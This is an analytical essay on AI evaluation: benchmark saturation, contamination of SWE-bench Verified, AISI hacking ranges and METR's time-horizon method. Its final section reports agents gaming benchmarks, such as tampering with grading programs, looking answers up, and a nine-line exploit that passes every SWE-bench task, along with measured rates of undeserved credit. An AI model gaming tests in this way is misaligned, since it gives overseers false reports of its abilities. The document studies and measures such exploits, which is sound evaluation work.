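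The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues have no independent estimate of the ceiling, so they use the best score so far, which automatically puts the best model at the ceiling. Five models that all scored about 10% would get an index near 1. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, but this means the index measures how closely scores cluster and can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

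### How common saturation is

The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, many of them from the reports that large developers publish with their models. By the default index, 29 were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Using the full test sizes could only lower the count of 29, because a larger effective sample always reduces the index. The conference paper and the slides both report 29.

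Keeping a test's questions private did not seem to help prevent saturation, but the evidence is thin. One copy of Akhtar and colleagues' conference paper counts 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, while a copy that one of them posted separately counts 52 and 8. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, from about 48% to 24%, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time. Four or eight benchmarks are too few to support the slides' claim that private test sets don't prevent saturation.

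Keeping a benchmark's answers private would matter even if it didn't slow saturation, because a top score is much more likely to reflect ability when models couldn't have seen the answers.

The effect of age is also uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. They say in the abstract that saturation increases with age, but in the main text they describe the trend as modest and not statistically significant. When they put all the properties into one statistical model, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The number of items predicts saturation partly because it is in the formula for the index.

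Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Tests with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though age may still explain part of that gap.

### What a score near the ceiling implies

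A benchmark whose hardest task takes an expert an hour can't distinguish a model that can handle a day's work from one that can handle a month's. A top score is a lower bound on ability, like the reading on a bathroom scale that stops at 100 kg, which is the same for a person who weighs 101 kg and one who weighs 180 kg.

Small gaps near the ceiling can also hide large differences in how well agents do long tasks, because mistakes add up. The two agents in the earlier example, which got 99% and 99.9% of steps right, would be less than a point apart on a test of single steps but more than 50 points apart on tasks of 100 steps.

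The full argument from saturation to an overhang has six steps:

1. The best models score near the benchmark's ceiling.
2. They got those scores by using the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
3. They therefore have enough of that ability for nearly all its tasks.
4. The benchmark has no harder tasks, so it can't show where their ability ends.
5. Their ability extends well beyond the benchmark.
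6. Nobody has measured or used the extra ability, so there is an overhang.

The first four steps are sound if the second is true. The fifth doesn't follow, because the person on the scale might weigh exactly 100 kg. Saturation is compatible with a large hidden margin but doesn't prove there is one. It does remove a reason to think the margin is small, since a score of 40% would at least have shown where the model starts to fail with that harness and budget.

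To estimate the margin, you need information from outside the test. The margin is probably large if models reached the ceiling two years ago and have improved on everything else since, but it could be close to zero if they reached it last month. The sixth step also needs a separate check, because another test may already have measured what this one can't.

This kind of hidden ability doesn't appear in the elicitation gap on the saturated benchmark. If the ceiling is 96% and a model scores 94%, no harness or budget can add more than 2 points. Someone comparing harnesses on that benchmark would conclude that they're about equally good. To find the hidden ability, the tester needs harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

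### Other reasons for the same scores

The second step goes wrong most often. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that the questions or answers were in the model's training data or that the model could look them up during the test. Contamination raises a score without a matching gain in ability.

A developer can also train a model for a test without a leak, for instance by practising on similar tasks or keeping whichever version scores best. The model gains a real ability, but it may be narrow and depend on the test's format. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of such optimisation push models' scores on old benchmarks closer together, although they say their data can't establish the cause.

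Faulty questions usually lower the highest score a model can reach, sometimes to far below 100%, because a good model will fail a question that has a wrong answer key or omits something needed to answer it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated such ceilings for several hacking benchmarks in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In one of them, ExploitGym, a model must take control of software by using one of 898 known flaws. The benchmark's makers think that only 60–70% of those flaws allow this under the default settings, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks. A model that scores 60% therefore has little room left to improve on this benchmark.

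Faulty items can also help expose contamination. If a task is nearly impossible to pass from the information given, a model that passes it probably got the missing information elsewhere.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has had most of these problems at once. For about 18 months it was a standard test of agents' programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to pass tests the agent can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from the original SWE-bench, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for faults.

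By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

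In 49 of these, the hidden tests accepted only solutions that matched some implementation detail of the original fix. In one case, the tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. For example, one original fix dealt with three separate bugs, but the task described only one of them. The rest had other faults.

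If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. A model scoring 80.9% would then have solved almost all the sound tasks, and the faulty ones would explain most of the plateau. This estimate is rough because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some were evidently difficult but still solvable.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a setting named "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from Django's release notes during training.

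OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, and used it to prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same test had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

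The faulty tests had lowered scores while contamination raised them, and a score of 80% doesn't show how large either effect was. OpenAI showed that the models had been trained on some of the tasks and found evidence that this raised their scores, but it didn't estimate by how much.

Scores then rose past the apparent ceiling. The blog Live in the Future reports a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in the same month. If the other 418 tasks were sound, Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the 82 faulty ones, and Mythos Preview at least 51. The models may have remembered the answers, become better at guessing what the hidden tests required, or both. Such guessing is a real skill, since a programmer who knows a project well can often predict what its developers would name a function.

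Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an attempt to rule out memorization. A Claude model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and estimated how likely each solution was to have come from memory. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models being compared. At one threshold, which removed 8–15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the check would probably miss a model that remembered only that a setting called "edit_only" was needed and wrote the rest of the code itself.

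The saturation index would not have caught any of this. According to Live in the Future, the fifth-best model in April was 7.4 points behind Opus 4.7. That gives an index of about 0.63, which counts as "moderate", or practically zero with the full 500 items. The benchmark could still separate the models two months after OpenAI had abandoned it, but some of what separated them may have been how much of the test each had seen. Epoch AI marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses 484 of the tasks. (Whether the projects' maintainers would accept the code that passes is a separate problem.)

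### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about how a model will do on other tasks:

| What explains the scores | A harder test of the same skill | New private tasks of equal difficulty | Problems nobody has solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability beyond the test | Good scores, with clear gaps between models | About the same score | Some successes |
| Leaked answers | Poor scores | A much lower score | No successes |
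| Training aimed at the test | Good scores only if the format is similar | A lower score, especially if the format changes | Few successes |
| Faulty items holding scores down | Clear gaps between models again, if its items are sound | A higher score | Little bearing |

New private tasks are the best check for leaked answers. Of the three methods, only a harder test measures how far a model's ability exceeds what the saturated benchmark can show. Open problems offer the most convincing single successes because there is no known answer to leak. They are less useful for estimating how often a model succeeds, since people tend to hear about the solutions and not the failed attempts.

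For programming, results on the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro suggest that some of the progress was real. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's published scores, puts the model roughly three months ahead of the trend on that benchmark. It also warns that the model may have memorised some of the tasks, so the results aren't conclusive.

It's hard to make new tasks exactly as difficult as the old ones. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. You'd expect a drop like this if its training data had included information about the old flaws. But OpenAI rebuilt the test because the original could no longer separate its models, and the new flaws may be harder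 to exploit. Researchers could check by comparing the model's scores on flaws that became public shortly before and shortly after the end of its training data. The two groups should be about equally hard, so a much lower score on the later flaws would suggest that the model had memorized the earlier ones.

### AISI's hacking ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has replaced its own tests with harder ones several times. In its simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", an agent has to break in and carry an attack through to the end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves systems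 that control industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing section, so the failure wasn't evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the best models. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

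By December AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

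| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

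These results show that inferring hidden ability from a saturated benchmark can be right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the older range, The Last Ones, but the harder range, Zero Energy, revealed no large margin of hidden ability. GPT-6 Astra, however, could do far more than The Last Ones could measure. Testers needed the harder range to distinguish the two cases, because a very high score on the older one was compatible with both.

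But a single range exaggerates the difference between the models. Breaking into a network takes many successive steps, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn constant failure into constant success. Twelve successes in twelve runs on this network are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed there at least 78% of the time, but much weaker evidence about other networks. Sol's failures apply only to the harness and budget that AISI used.

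The conditions were also easier than a real attack. The models had their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had noted that its earlier ranges also lacked defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. The 100% success rate therefore gives a lower bound on the models' ability against this kind of network, but it is weak evidence of how they would do against a well-defended one. Like the range it replaced, Zero Energy is already too easy to show how much harder a network would have to be before GPT-6.2 Astra failed. The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, but no longer in success rate.

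Tests that GPT-6 Astra hasn't maxed out give a better idea of the size of the improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on realistic attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also set both models to look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, a test on which leaked answers are much less of a worry. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. The improvement is large on every test, but it looks much less like a jump from nothing to everything than it does on Zero Energy. (Sol actually did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not mean much for models.)

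### A jump in one skill and an unclear gain in another

Saturated tests also confused the debate over Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had announced a leap in hacking ability and restricted access to the model. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's less restricted GPT-5.5 did just as well. *How good is Mythos?* found the two models essentially tied on every comparable hacking test.

Epoch AI's review in June found two reasons for the disagreement. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. And many of the benchmarks used to compare GPT-5.5 with the stronger April version were close to saturated, so the April version had little room to score higher.

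Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, including the newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which models had not yet reached the maximum score. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. These estimates are uncertain, with slightly overlapping ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's own tests on real software are consistent with Mythos Preview's lead, since it often managed to run code of its choice on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

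Finding flaws is a different skill. Epoch AI couldn't find an unsaturated benchmark for it, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies.

That looks like a leap in ability, but spending had risen too. Anthropic's programme for those companies came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them on that scale. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw may be a good deal easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.)

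Epoch AI also points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. If it has almost no flaws left, an excellent model and a good one will both find very little, so the results can't show which is better, as with a saturated benchmark.

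A fairer test would be to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same less-examined code, then count the real flaws each finds. If the older model found most of them, the surge in April and May would be evidence of an overhang in models people already had but weren't paying to use. If it found few, Mythos Preview would be a real advance in finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

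## What happened when METR's time-horizon test ran short of hard tasks?

METR's time-horizon test reports a length of time instead of a percentage, so in principle a better model can always get a longer time. But the test needs tasks hard enough for the best agents to fail, and METR ran short of them in 2026.

### How the method works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get from a set of tasks to a time horizon:

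1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 2 hours and 8 hours average to 4 hours. If there is no usable time, someone estimates one.
2. An agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check the passes that look suspicious.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
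4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Together with h, it determines the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the agent has at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

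METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are closely related, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. To compute the confidence interval, it draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. It is often misread as the time the agent works, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already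 knew the code might need much less time. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or hacking.

### The 2025 trend and the larger suite

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

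METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the smaller suite. The other 26 had estimated lengths, so the part of the test that mattered most for new models relied mainly on judgements of how long a task would take.

METR ran 14 models on the new suite. Five of them show the pattern, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the two newest:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) |
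|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Estimates for old models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one when measured from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured from 2024. Measured from 2019, it stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

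The new suite reduced the uncertainty at the upper end, as METR wanted. The top of Opus 4.5's interval went from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But even then, METR noted that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

### Twelve hours, give or take

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March, METR lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) explains the change in a note on how modelling assumptions affect its results.

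The error was in the curve fitting. METR's software subtracted a penalty of β², where β is the curve's slope, from each curve's likelihood score, which favoured shallow slopes. For a strong model, a shallower slope means a longer horizon. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks that take 1.2 hours, and almost no tasks are long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%. The curve reaches 50% at about 12 hours if β is 0.60, and at about 15 hours if β is 0.55. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while those of mid-range models changed less.

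Once the error was fixed, other reasonable choices still moved the estimate a lot:

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10.5 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| The same slope for all models | a little over 8 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
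| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the third row, the model's horizon went down even though METR gave it extra successes. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. To fit those failures, the curve has to become shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out. A few failures on five-minute tasks can therefore add hours to a model's measured horizon.

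Using the same slope for every model also gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. That is a good reason to prefer the estimate of a little over 8 hours, although the difference between 8 and 12 hours is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Leaving out the suite's public tasks took almost five hours off Opus 4.6's horizon, which shows how much a few tasks matter. Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The model may just be very good at optimisation problems, which make up most of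 RE-Bench.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of 4. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, because a task can rank among the longest through measurement error as well as true length. METR corrects for this crudely, by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changes and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction suggests that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25–40% lower, though METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

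The 80% horizon is even less reliable. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) points out in a January note on the method's limitations that a model that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes shallower. For recent models, using other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%.

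### Why the top of the range is vague

The time-horizon test was not yet saturated by the previous section's definition. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counts 19 software tasks in METR's data that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, so there was still room for a higher score. However, estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and METR had none longer than 30 hours.

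METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, an agent with a 24-hour horizon looks very similar to one with a 12-hour horizon:

| Length of task | Success rate with a 12-hour horizon | Success rate with a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 50% |

Doubling the horizon never changes the success rate by much more than 10 percentage points. If an agent solves about half of 31 long tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about 9 points from chance alone. Running the agent more times on the same tasks reduces this error only a little, because the agent tends to solve a given task either every time or never.

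The problem got worse with the next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. At the same time, METR put a notice on its chart that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

If an agent solves four of five such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on them runs from about 28% to 99%. If all five take 16 hours and β is 0.6, the lower figure corresponds to a horizon of about 3 hours and the upper one to about 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Results on shorter tasks rule out the most extreme values, so METR's interval is much narrower, but they constrain the bottom of the range more than the top. With 40 successes on 50 long tasks, the interval for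 the success rate would shrink to about 66–90%.

The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, but METR may still be able to tell the models apart. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and both models took the same ones. If those tasks are unusually easy for their length, both horizons are too long. METR can therefore be fairly confident that one model is better than another while being very unsure how many hours either can manage.

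### Longer tests

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are hard to write, and timing people on them is expensive. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split among people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical example of a long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Most real jobs that take several days also involve other people or depend on knowledge that's hard to put into instructions.

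One approach METR and Epoch AI tried together was MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents have to rebuild existing programs. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task it thought would take a human engineer weeks. But models had partly saturated the benchmark while it was still in development, and its tasks were less representative than the ones METR already had. Rebuilding a program is unusually well-defined work, because the original defines what the new version should do.

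METR published its larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the skills that matter for speeding up AI research, which the rest of the title says "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than those in the January suite, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

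That is about 110 days, between the January suite's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It is also within the January interval for the period since 2023 (107 to 161 days). So the new tasks give no sign that progress has slowed and no convincing evidence that it has sped up.

Models did worse where a program couldn't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

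One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, as it can in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because it may take months to prove right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results.

These results limit what a time horizon can show about hidden ability. An agent that can do a week of programming may be unable to do an hour of other kinds of work. But testers can't easily make up for failures with repeated attempts when a person has to read and judge each one, so failing these tasks is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than failing programming tasks would be.

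### Were the earlier estimates too low?

In January, METR compared the same models on its old task suite and a new one with longer tasks, which is the most direct way to check whether the old suite had greatly understated their ability. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, o3's by 29% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The old suite had probably understated GPT-5's horizon somewhat, but all three new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, and the new tasks mostly made the estimates more precise.

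In MirrorCode, Opus 4.6 completed a job worth weeks of work after METR had put its horizon at 12 hours. That doesn't necessarily show a much larger gap, because a model can succeed at some tasks longer than its horizon. If you extend METR's curve well beyond its data, you would expect Opus 4.6 to solve about a fifth of 100-hour tasks, and you'd expect those successes on well-defined programming jobs like this one. Cotra gives similar examples, such as agents writing a web browser or a compiler, and thinks the agents did better than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest.

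The November results provide a rougher check. Doubling Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon from February 2026 every 131 days gives 40 hours in September, so a horizon of about a working week in the autumn is close to the old trend. If Opus 4.6's true horizon had been 66 hours, the top of its interval, the best models would apparently have become worse since February, which is implausible.

This comparison is inexact, because the new suite has different tasks and "about a working week" is a loose description. But it suggests that the old estimates for the best models were imprecise rather than far too low. With so few hard tasks, the old suite could have missed a very large overhang in programming ability, but the longer tasks haven't revealed one.

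### Are the hours the right unit?

A different criticism is that human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

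log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and β is the same for every model. METR's assumption is the special case in which f is a straight line.

The line f was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it was nearly flat. A half-hour task was therefore hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. This made raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

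Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models on tasks left out of the fitting. Both were more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures, and most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For some of these, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. AI models in this range are now old, so the correction affects the history of the trend more than estimates for current agents.

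Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. METR's method may therefore track general ability at software tasks quite well but be less successful at converting it into human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth on the chart, since their calculations, like METR's, don't use release dates.

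The kink suggests that f may also bend for longer tasks. METR's data contained no tasks longer than 30 hours when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it, and they see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond that point. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for agents than 30-hour ones, a horizon could triple with little change in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, a real improvement might barely lengthen the horizon. In some other fields the method may not work at all. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed barely predicted whether models would succeed.

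### How much of the trend survives

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyzed the human times. METR treats each task's length as an exact number, even when it comes from one or two people or from a guess. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move all of them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

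Both findings can be true because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is 2.3 times longer and the doubling time stays the same. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. An error of that size matters a lot for judging whether an agent can do a particular job today, but much less for estimating when agents will be able to do work ten times as long.

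METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. This probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who finish are likely to be faster and more skilled. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR's correction for errors in task lengths had lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. The two corrections would roughly cancel out if applied together, but nobody has combined them in a single analysis.

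The steady doubling of time horizons so far also doesn't establish how they will grow next. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible models to the January data and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons already far exceed what OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

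ErnestScribbler names one possible error that could change the doubling time itself, and has asked METR for the data to test it. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would be shorter than a typical professional's. The gap would then be larger on long tasks than on short ones. If the shortest tasks have the right lengths but the longest take twice as long as METR estimates, the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5 in the same period. The true doubling time would be about 12% shorter than METR's figure.

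## What does it show when an agent exploits its test?

A time horizon, like any other score, rests on the assumption that an agent passes a task by doing the work. Agents sometimes cheat instead, for example by finding the answer online or tampering with the program that grades them. Researchers call this benchmark exploitation, or reward hacking. It makes the score a poor measure of the intended skill, and the score is usually too high. But the exploit may have required a different skill that nobody was testing, in which case the model has a capability that its scores don't reflect.

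The harder an exploit is, the more it reveals about the agent's abilities. Reading an answer that somebody left in a file shows that the test is bad but reveals very little about the agent, while breaking into another company's servers reveals a good deal. For cases in between, it helps to ask whether anyone had already measured the skill involved and whether weaker models do the same. If weaker models do, the ability isn't new, although people may have overlooked it in all of the models.

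### Shortcuts that take little skill

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easy it is to cheat on ten popular agent benchmarks. They built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for weaknesses and then write an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. It found 219 distinct flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a nine-line file turned every result into a pass.

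BenchJack's exploits show what an agent could do, which may be far more than agents normally do. The exploits used only information and actions available to a model during the test, but BenchJack had studied the whole benchmark beforehand, and its only job was to beat it. Wang and colleagues also had BenchJack alternate between finding and repairing flaws. On four benchmarks without fatal design faults, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. After three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could find no way to cheat on two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld.

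Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, had GPT-5.5 read 2,385 transcripts of real runs, which record step by step what an agent did. A run counted against the benchmark only if a shortcut or a marking fault earned the agent credit it didn't deserve. A run in which the agent opened a hidden file but didn't use it was not counted.

| Benchmark | Runs examined | Runs with undeserved credit |
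|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 67% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 10% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5% |
| An internal version of BrowseComp | 300 | 1% |
| Five others | 820 | none |

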